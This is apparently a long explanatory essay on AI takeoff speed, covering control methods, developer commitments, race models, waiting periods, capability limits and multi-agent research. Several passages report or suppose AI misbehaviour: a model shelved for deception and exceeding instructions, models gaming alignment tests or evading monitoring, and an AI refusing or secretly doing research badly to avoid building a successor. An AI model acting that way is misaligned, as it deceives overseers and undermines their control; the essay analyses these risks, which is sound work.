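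These rules leave room for exceptions. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reviews a critic's complaints about Anthropic, including that the company abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. If control turns out to be hard, both companies could find reasons to loosen their rules when following them would become a heavy burden.

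### Whether control methods carry over

A control method that works on today's AI might also work on much stronger AI. If it doesn't, developers may need to invent a new method just once or for every new system. Suppose a bound developer needs ten generations of AI to get from human level to superintelligence, and each generation takes a month to build.

| Control methods | Example | Total time |
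|---|---|---|
| Current methods carry over | No extra time | 10 months |
| Stronger AI needs a new method, which then works for every generation | Two years to invent it | 34 months |
| Every generation needs a method of its own | Six months for each | 70 months |

A single hard problem in control can delay a fast takeoff without making its final stage any slower. In the 34-month takeoff, almost nothing would happen for two years, and then all ten generations would arrive within ten months. Developers might also have more chips and untried ideas by the end of the wait, so the generations could arrive faster than they would have without it.

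If every generation needs its own control method, the delay sets a minimum generation time, which Ord showed is enough to prevent runaway growth. That minimum could disappear if AI helped invent the methods. If each new method took half as long as the previous one, the ten would take about 12 months instead of 60, and takeoff would last 22 months. But people would have to trust control methods designed by AI, which requires reliable ways of checking them.

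For an unbound developer, the same differences change the risk more than the pace. It builds ten generations in ten months in every row, but in the last two rows it has no method that works.

The evidence so far suggests that some methods carry over but that developers have to keep adding to them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to get round its safeguards much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of new training techniques. But eWeek reports that OpenAI considered its original safety framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. That framework lasted less than three years, while people still did most of the research. If AI compressed the next three years of progress into a few months, a framework might become obsolete within months.

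Success in aligning current models is weak evidence about stronger ones. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought most language models were pretty well aligned when he wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He preferred one of them to a median human as a source of values, though he called it close. He was still very worried about future systems. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay is much more pessimistic about current models, so researchers disagree even about the systems they can examine.

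### Whether AI would hold itself back

If control is hard and developers are not constrained, the speed of takeoff may depend on the AI's own goals. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the usual view that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more intelligence.

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes this. He turns the standard argument for fearing AI around and applies it to the AI:

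1. People have reason to fear a more capable AI, because it may have different goals and they may be unable to stop it.
2. An AI that builds a more capable successor is in the same position.
3. If the AI understands this and does not know how to align the successor, it should expect the successor to work against its goals.
4. It therefore has a reason not to build one until it has solved alignment.

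The argument depends on the order in which AI gains certain abilities. In an interview with Lawfare, Salib said he expects the danger of self-improvement to be somewhat lower if AI can recognise the risk before it can improve itself. An AI that gained these abilities in the opposite order might go ahead without seeing any danger. An AI that already knew how to align a successor by the time it could build one would have no reason to wait. On this argument, AI would delay only while it can build a successor and understands the danger but can't yet remove it.

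An AI might try to preserve its goals by modifying itself in small steps and undoing any step that changed them. Salib answers that once its goals had changed, the AI would not want to change them back. It would have to predict the change just before it happened, and Salib doubts it could do that unless it understood its own workings well enough to monitor them.

Salib's argument applies to improvements that change an AI's mind, but an AI that simply runs faster, or on more chips, keeps the same goals. Much of the acceleration in Eth and Davidson's loop comes from gains of this kind, so the argument applies less to a labour explosion than to an intelligence explosion. It may also apply less to an AI with a simple goal, which could be easier to pass on to a successor than people's complicated values.

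An AI that can't reliably align its successor may still decide to build one. Suppose it expects to achieve 10% of what it wants without a successor, 90% with a successor that shares its goals, and nothing with a successor that has other goals. It should build the successor if the chance of shared goals is more than one in nine. If it expected to achieve 80% without a successor, the chance would have to be more than eight in nine. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month has little to lose, so it is closer to the first case. Salib's argument is much stronger for an AI that is already secure.

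AI systems might also reach different decisions from one another. Some might not care whether later systems keep their goals, and only one would need to go ahead to start the process. The others would then face a more capable rival whatever they did, so they would have less reason to wait.

The most damaging reply to Salib is that people build AI and don't need its agreement. Developers already train each new model to replace the last. An AI's reluctance can slow this only if the AI can refuse, or can do the work badly without anyone noticing. Good control would prevent both, and so prevent the slowdown Salib describes. Without good control, the AI's reluctance might slow progress, but to the developer it would look like unreliable research. Salib's argument shows how the difficulty of controlling AI might slow takeoff even when nothing obliges developers to slow down. It doesn't show that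 a slow takeoff is likely, because it fails if the AI is indifferent, desperate or obedient.

### Less time to develop control

Faster progress, in turn, leaves less time to work out how to control the resulting AI. Suppose a developer takes 11 months to build a model and one month to test it. If AI cuts the building time to one month but testing still takes a month, the whole cycle becomes six times faster and testing takes up half of it. The developer can accept spending that share of the cycle on testing, or it can shorten the tests and learn less about each model just as the models become more capable.

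OpenAI has already met a mild form of this problem. It says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its testing has to keep up. It has built a growing set of automated evaluations and still has experts examine models in depth. But an automated test is useful only if it measures what it is meant to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment tests.

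AI could also speed up research on control. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's plan to build automated researchers that work under human supervision, and to use each generation to make the next one safer and easier to control. If AI sped up control and capability research equally, control would keep pace however fast takeoff was.

AI may speed up control research less than capability research. A developer can often score an improvement in capability automatically, for example by counting how many programming problems a model solves. It is much harder to score whether a model would behave well in an untested situation, and Redwood Research's essay finds AI least trustworthy on tasks that are hard to check. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times faster and control research three times faster. After a year, a developer that didn't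 wait for control research would have made ten years' worth of progress on capability and three years' worth on control. A developer that needed a year of control research for each year of capability research would have to slow its capability research to three times the human pace.

For bound developers, rapid progress partly slows itself, because it creates a backlog of safety work that delays the next step. Lehane says OpenAI accepts in principle that it should put certain safety bars first if it can't meet them without slowing the growth of capability. Unbound developers aren't slowed in this way, so their backlog keeps growing.

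Safety assessments also go out of date sooner if a fast takeoff is possible. Cotra argues that it is hard to confidently put an upper limit on the risk even over months, because nobody knows whether self-improvement will suddenly produce AI that can overpower governments. If a developer bound by safety rules took this seriously, it would have to repeat its assessments often, so controlling its AI would take more work even before the takeoff began.

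### How much control slows developers now

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because of how it behaved (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

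The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and that it could do more complex tasks with less human help. Developers need an AI that can work for days without asking questions to speed up research, but such an AI is also harder to keep within limits, so controlling it can take more work.

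The shelving shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a lot to keep its models under control. It also shows that alignment did not automatically carry over from one model to the next in the same family, since GPT-6 Astra had passed its own safety process shortly before. But the delay to the public was short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after it had planned to release GPT-6.1. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, the company said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

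Slower releases don't necessarily mean a slower takeoff. An unreleased model can still help its developer build the next one, so control slows capability directly only when it restricts training or internal use. OpenAI, for example, paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements when it could not rule out that the first Astra model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. These cases are better evidence than withheld releases that control can slow AI progress, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a takeoff.

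Controlling AI may have taken little effort so far mainly because AI has been too weak to need much control. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this claim for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

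Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, if they are right about why the risk was low, a good safety record up to July is little evidence of whether control is easy, because a developer could have had the same record with poor control.

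Limited capability may not provide this protection for much longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much greater access to the company's data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If they had, AI was starting to contribute substantially to its own improvement before anyone had shown that safeguards could replace limited capability as the main source of safety. A bound developer in that position would have to put more resources into control just as its AI became able to speed up research.

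## Deliberate slowing and competition between developers

Developers can also slow down to gain time even when no test has failed, but most forecasts of a fast takeoff assume they won't. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence "without any slowdown interventions". Eth and Davidson's estimate for a software intelligence explosion has a similar condition.

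Such forecasts describe what would happen if nobody intervened. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 60% if no developers slow down and 10% if they do, and there is a 30% chance that they will. The overall chance of a fast takeoff is then 45%. Giving 60% as the overall chance assumes that nobody will slow down.

A forecast can also change what people do. Jurkovic uses the short timeline to argue for a pause or "aggressive pacing" within 6 to 12 months. The slowdown might come from the companies, from California, or from the federal government after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. If any of them acted, superintelligence would arrive later than early 2028, but the forecast would still have been correct.

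Takeoff speed is therefore partly a choice, but a company that slows down alone may just hand the lead to a rival.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
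- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution always costs speed.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. The number *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

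The teams choose once, at the same time. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

*s* = μ / (*ne*)

up to a maximum of 1. A team benefits from its own caution only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, so with more teams each has less reason to be careful.

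If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. The runner-up can win by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. That is worth *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore cut corners if *s* is above Δ/*e*, and the leader can safely go no higher than

*s* = Δ / *e*

again up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), with the same maximum. For μ = 2 and *e* = 1, these equations give the following chances of disaster.

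| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column. In the last column, it does so by narrowing the leader's average margin from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

Knowing rivals' capabilities increases the risk when two teams are almost level, because both can see that a small cut in safety will decide the race. A team that can't see its rivals has little reason to think so. But the same knowledge can reduce the risk when one team is far ahead, because the leader can be careful and still expect to win. With μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 and two teams, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if they know each other's.

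Enmity matters about as much as the number of teams. In the last column of the table, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk with five teams from 67% to 45%, nearly as low as the risk with two teams when *e* is 1.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of a single prize. If the runner-up also ends up with a powerful AI and a share of the market, as Christiano and Hanson would expect, a team loses less by finishing second and has less reason to cut corners. The model also leaves out control methods that speed up research by letting developers hand more of it to AI. Its teams can't bargain, watch what the others do and respond, or ask a government to set a minimum *s* for all of them. Real companies can do all three, so the model is best read as describing what happens when they don't.

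### What a lead is worth

The equation *s* = Δ/*e* also gives a reason for optimism, because a leader whose margin Δ is at least *e* can be as careful as it likes and still win. For example, a company three months ahead can spend two of those months on safety and still be first.

Amodei (2026) estimates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

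A fast takeoff would not necessarily lengthen these margins. Suppose the leader automates its research three months before its nearest rival and then works ten times faster. By the time the rival automates, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. But if the rival then works just as fast, it needs only three months to cover the same ground. The leader can still pause for only about three months before the rival catches up, although it may learn more in that time because it has more advanced AI to study. It also loses most of its margin if someone steals its model, so better security protects the time it has for safety work.

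A company needs a lead before it can use that lead to slow down. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which the company stays near the front and shows that responsible practices are possible. He says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this strategy also leads rivals to race to superintelligence. In the model, another strong team near the front narrows the leader's margin, even if that team is the most careful of all. Every company can also believe that it is the careful one, and none can be sure when to stop racing and use its lead to slow down.

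### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In November 2026, Anthropic was about to start pretraining its next model but postponed it by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

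The delay probably has a tiny effect on takeoff. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The figure is small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and existing models keep finding better methods, which the training run can use when it starts. The company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given in the meantime. If that model would have made research 6% faster, for example, six weeks without it would set research back by about two and a half days.

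Anthropic may also be slowing its research a little. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) says the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He is judging how much Anthropic gives up to its competitors, so his view is compatible with dangerous AI arriving two or three days later. Anyone who forecasts no "substantial" slowdown has to specify whether they mean a developer's loss to its competitors or the delay in dangerous AI.

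Anthropic's other step could have a larger effect, though it looks smaller. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency lengthen it. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the effect of such waits if they applied throughout takeoff.

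| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The longer wait delays both milestones, but it delays the second by more, adding very roughly one and a half to three months to the time between them. It therefore slows takeoff as well as postponing it. A delay to a single training run can't have this effect because it happens only once, while a waiting period applies to every new generation.

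*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's takeoff model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. Waiting periods would therefore set a firm minimum for Ord's generation time only if research stopped during the wait or the older model were of little use.

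Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days per generation of models is hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving towards a cliff in thick fog. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six generations of models remain once self-improvement takes off. The waits would then add at most 84 days, and only if all research stopped during each one.

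The details of a waiting rule affect how easily a company could get around it. The 60-to-90-day estimates generously assume that every small improvement has to wait. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that the company file a digital fingerprint of each model version with an auditor and use that version only for safety tests until the wait is over. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The company could still train the next version, because a ban on training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing and would let unused research pile up.

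### Limits on capability

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI wants the rules to be shared so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

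As a yardstick, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a text of *N* words or word fragments and gives each one a probability *p* just before seeing it. Then

loss = −(1/*N*) × (the sum of ln *p* over the whole text)

perplexity = e^loss

where e is the base of natural logarithms. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure about a week earlier and published the company's own figures. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki said that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

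Publishing these figures could be dangerous, because in the race model companies that learn they are nearly level may become less careful. But companies can't check that others are keeping to an agreed limit unless they share the figures. Publishing them is therefore most useful if an agreement follows, and could make the race worse if none does.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

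One problem with a limit on loss is that it misses what models learn from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

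Kaplan also thinks companies could very easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite because it gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

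The remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

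The third of those measures bears most directly on takeoff speed. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then most likely build even smarter systems without breaking the limit. They still support the proposal as a starting point that others could improve.

They also worry about what happens when a limit ends. If a cap on perplexity were lifted after a year in which researchers kept finding better algorithms, a company could use the whole year's discoveries in its next training run. Takeoff would start later but might go faster. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI builds up some unused progress like this, and that this buildup does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Lifting a limit in small steps or restricting research on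 algorithms would reduce the jump.

### Who slows down, and what they hold back

Holding back a release does little to slow takeoff while the developer can still use the model internally. Delaying one training run mostly changes when takeoff starts. To make takeoff itself slower, developers have to keep each new generation of models out of AI research, or restrict the research directly, for example by capping the computing power it may use. How long they can keep this up depends on which other developers do the same.

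| Who slows down | Time before others catch up | What they must hold back to slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| One leading developer | Rarely more than a few months | Its own use of each new model for AI research |
| All leading American developers | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | The same, at every company |
| The United States and China | No fixed limit, if both comply and no other country catches up | Computing power for AI research, as well as large training runs |

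One developer can slow the world's takeoff only while it leads. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 14-day waiting rule would delay the leader by 37 days over the whole takeoff, and the leader could probably wait that long and stay ahead. A 60-day rule would delay it by 126 days, which could use up its entire lead. A lone developer's delay is therefore more useful as an example, if others copy it, than for the time it adds directly.

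If all the leading American developers adopted the 60-day rule, the same 126 days would fit within their lead over Chinese models, assuming that lead is at least six months. An agreement among the companies might be enough, though a law would better assure each company that the others were complying.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether a delay of that size is enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Lifland answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as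 America could without losing. The AI Futures Project had proposed in July that superintelligence be delayed until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

An agreement lasting that long would have to cover research as well as training. If it limited only large training runs, laboratories could keep improving their algorithms for more than a decade while the world's stock of chips grew. A state that then broke the agreement might go through takeoff faster than anyone could have in 2027.

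## How many AI agents acting together change the pace

A laboratory that can run one AI researcher can usually run thousands, so takeoff speed depends on what agents achieve together as well as on how good each one is. People make three claims about this, any of which could be true without the others. Many agents add up to a larger research workforce, which should speed up progress. A group may also be able to do things that none of its members can, which would make the group itself a route to superintelligence. And if many rival systems improve side by side, it may be that none can pull ahead, which people often take to mean a slower takeoff.

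### A larger workforce

Two agents that have the same idea on the same day do the work of one. Economists who study growth allow for this overlap with an exponent, λ (lambda):

effective research effort = *N*^λ

where *N* is the number of researchers. If λ is 1, nobody's work overlaps and twice as many researchers produce twice the effort. If λ is below 1, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect, each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

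| Increase in the number of agents | Effort at λ = 0.5 | Effort at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 6.3 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 40 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 251 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 63,000 times |

Researchers have not settled on a value of λ even for human teams, and it could be higher or lower for AI teams. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to try the same things, which lowers λ. But they can read one another's notes in seconds, and a coordinator can give each agent a different experiment, which raises it.

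The exponent λ matters most when AI first takes over research. Chan and colleagues expect a leading developer to go from thousands of top researchers to the equivalent of millions. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold, someone who thinks λ is 0.8 expects nearly eight times as much research as someone who thinks it is 0.5, even if they agree about everything else.

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research, *r*. Estimates of *r* come from counting human researchers, who also duplicate one another's work, so the estimates already include the human λ. They need correcting only if AI teams duplicate more or less work than human teams do. For example, if human teams with a λ of 0.8 produced the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, AI teams with a λ of 0.5 would have returns of 1.4 × 0.5/0.8, or about 0.9, just below the threshold for runaway growth.

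Faster agents avoid overlap. Suppose the same chips can run either 100 agents at normal speed or 10 agents at ten times the speed. With a λ of 0.5, the 100 agents supply 10 units of effort and the 10 fast ones supply about 32. But running a model faster usually means using the chips less efficiently, so a developer has to balance numbers against speed.

### When adding agents does harm

A team can get less done as it grows, because its members spend time keeping up with each other. *N*^λ can't describe this, since it always rises with *N*. If each agent spends 1% of its time following each teammate's work, a team of 50 does the work of about 25 agents working alone. A team of 100 does the work of only one, because each member spends 99% of its time following the others.

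Better organisation removes most of this overhead. If the 100 agents split into ten groups of ten, and only the group leaders follow the other groups, the team does the work of about 90 agents. The overhead came from making every agent read all the others' work, and a developer can change that without better models or more chips.

Some work can't be divided among agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which breaks into separate pieces, a team with a central coordinator did about 80% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. AI research contains both kinds of work. A thousand agents can test a thousand small changes to a training method at once, but they have to work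 through an argument in order when each step depends on the last.

Organisation can also be a missing gear, a final piece that makes capability jump once it is in place. If 10,000 agents work with a λ of 0.5, they supply 100 units of effort. If dividing the work better raised λ to 0.8, they would immediately supply nearly 1,600, on the same chips and with the same model. Tests of individual agents would not predict this jump. But developers already experiment with how agents share work, so λ may well rise in small steps.

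### How many agents researchers run at once

The number of agents at OpenAI grew quickly during 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company's November report gave a figure of 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher in October, after an elevenfold rise. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

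The heaviest users were far above these averages. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June, users at the company's 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which means they had an average of more than 2.5 agents running at any time over the full 24 hours.

If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a person's, each researcher would have had the help of 3.1 extra colleagues in August and 5.7 in October. For values of λ between 0.5 and 0.8, total research effort, including the researcher's own, would have been 2.0 to 3.1 times the human-only level in August and 2.6 to 4.6 times in October. The assumption of equal value is doubtful, because an agent's running time can include hours spent on a mistake.

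Spending is an even worse guide to the number of agents. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson valued researchers' use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Running time took a little over two months to double between August and October. If both trends cover the same period, much of the extra spending went on more expensive hours rather than more agents.

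Human attention limits how many agents a researcher can run. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If each agent needs ten minutes of a person's attention for every hour it works, one researcher can keep at most six agents busy. To run hundreds each, researchers need either agents that require far less help or agents that supervise other agents. Agents have begun to supervise others, since OpenAI's counts of agents running at once include those that other agents started.

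### What a group can do that its members can't

A large enough organisation can build a modern chip factory, even though no one person knows how. A group of AI agents might likewise become superintelligent even if none of its members does. Bostrom called this *collective superintelligence*, to distinguish it from a mind that is faster or better than a human one.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up existing systems, a change of paradigm, AI that improves AI, and large groups of agents. Developers could follow several of them at once. Large groups of agents fit the paper's definition of superintelligence particularly well, because it requires a system to be more capable than large organisations of people. A single machine as clever as the cleverest person would not qualify, but ten million of them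 working well together might.

A group can gain abilities by specialising, as the chip factory shows, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. If one agent solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one solution. An observer who saw only the group's results would greatly overestimate each member's ability.

Giving the same problem to 300 copies of a model works only if something can recognise one right answer among 299 wrong ones, and if the copies fail independently. But copies of a model tend to fail on the same problems. If 40% of problems are too hard for every copy, the group can never solve more than 60%, however many copies it contains. Groups should therefore gain most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and least where judging an answer is as hard as finding it.

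The supply of agents could grow very quickly. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, 2.5 times as much investment in hardware, and algorithms that need a third as much computation. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold increase in effective compute per year. Ten years at that rate would be a ten-billionfold increase, enough to run more copies of each AI in use today than there are people alive.

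Overlap between the agents' work would make the effect on research smaller, though still large. If developers put all the extra compute into running more agents, research effort would grow by a factor of 3.2 a year at a λ of 0.5 and 6.3 a year at 0.8. Investment may not keep growing so fast, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload would still fall by a factor of at least four a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. With a constant budget and a λ of 0.5, research effort would double every year.

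Several things could hold this back. More advanced agents may need much more compute, so a developer would have to choose between better agents and more of them. Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity might use up much of the new supply competing with each other. Developers may also spend compute on experiments and simulations instead of on running agents. Tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks. If every gain in capability takes exponentially more compute, even tenfold yearly growth produces only steady progress.

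Genewein and colleagues also accept that some capabilities are beyond any group of today's agents, even with a very large compute budget. A million agents that all lack the idea behind a new paradigm may never find it. Large groups speed up takeoff mainly if their members are already capable enough, so this route probably depends on at least one of the other three routes.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a large collection of specialised AI services that could together do everything a superintelligence could. One might design circuits, another test software, and others develop new services. AI would then speed up AI research through improvements across the whole collection, without any single system rewriting itself. Each service would have a limited job and a limited budget, and people could decide which ones to build.

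Takeoff could still be fast in Drexler's picture, because if services did all the work of developing services, the feedback could be as strong as in Eth and Davidson's model. But people could intervene between services by inspecting the products that pass from one to the next. The main objection is that a general agent might be faster and cheaper, since no one would have to fit services together. Developers have partly moved toward general agents. Most of today's agents are copies of a few general models that take on different roles according to their instructions. These roles resemble Drexler's services, but agents in different roles can share the same weaknesses.

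### One leader or many

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether takeoff would be *local*, meaning that one project would improve so much faster than the rest of the world that it ended up more powerful than everyone else combined. The alternative was a spread-out takeoff, in which many projects and the wider economy speed up together.

Yudkowsky thought that a small team might find a few deep insights into how minds work, and that its AI would then use each improvement to find the next. Rivals would struggle to use those improvements, because knowledge built for one design of mind may be useless in another. He compared this to the rise of humans, whose better brains let them dominate the planet, while chimpanzees could not copy those brains or trade for them.

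Hanson took his model from economic history. Farming and industry each made the economy grow much faster, and the places that adopted them early gained a great deal, but others copied them and no single group took over the world. He argued that useful minds depend more on a vast store of knowledge than on a few insights. No project produces everything it needs, so each buys chips, tools and data from others, and its own ideas leak out. He concluded that a single team is unlikely to outgrow the economy that supplies it.

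Developments since then mostly support Hanson on how AI reaches human level. Language models needed much of the public internet and a global supply of chips. By Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so ideas have evidently spread between them. But Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about what happens once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, and the years when people did that work are much weaker evidence about that stage.

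*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* breaks the dispute over takeoff speed into separate factors, several of them from Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. It covers what would happen by default, excluding a government programme that deliberately gathers most of the world's research in one place.

| Factor | Favours one or a few leaders | Favours many rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in capability near human level | Large: one project gets there first | Absent |
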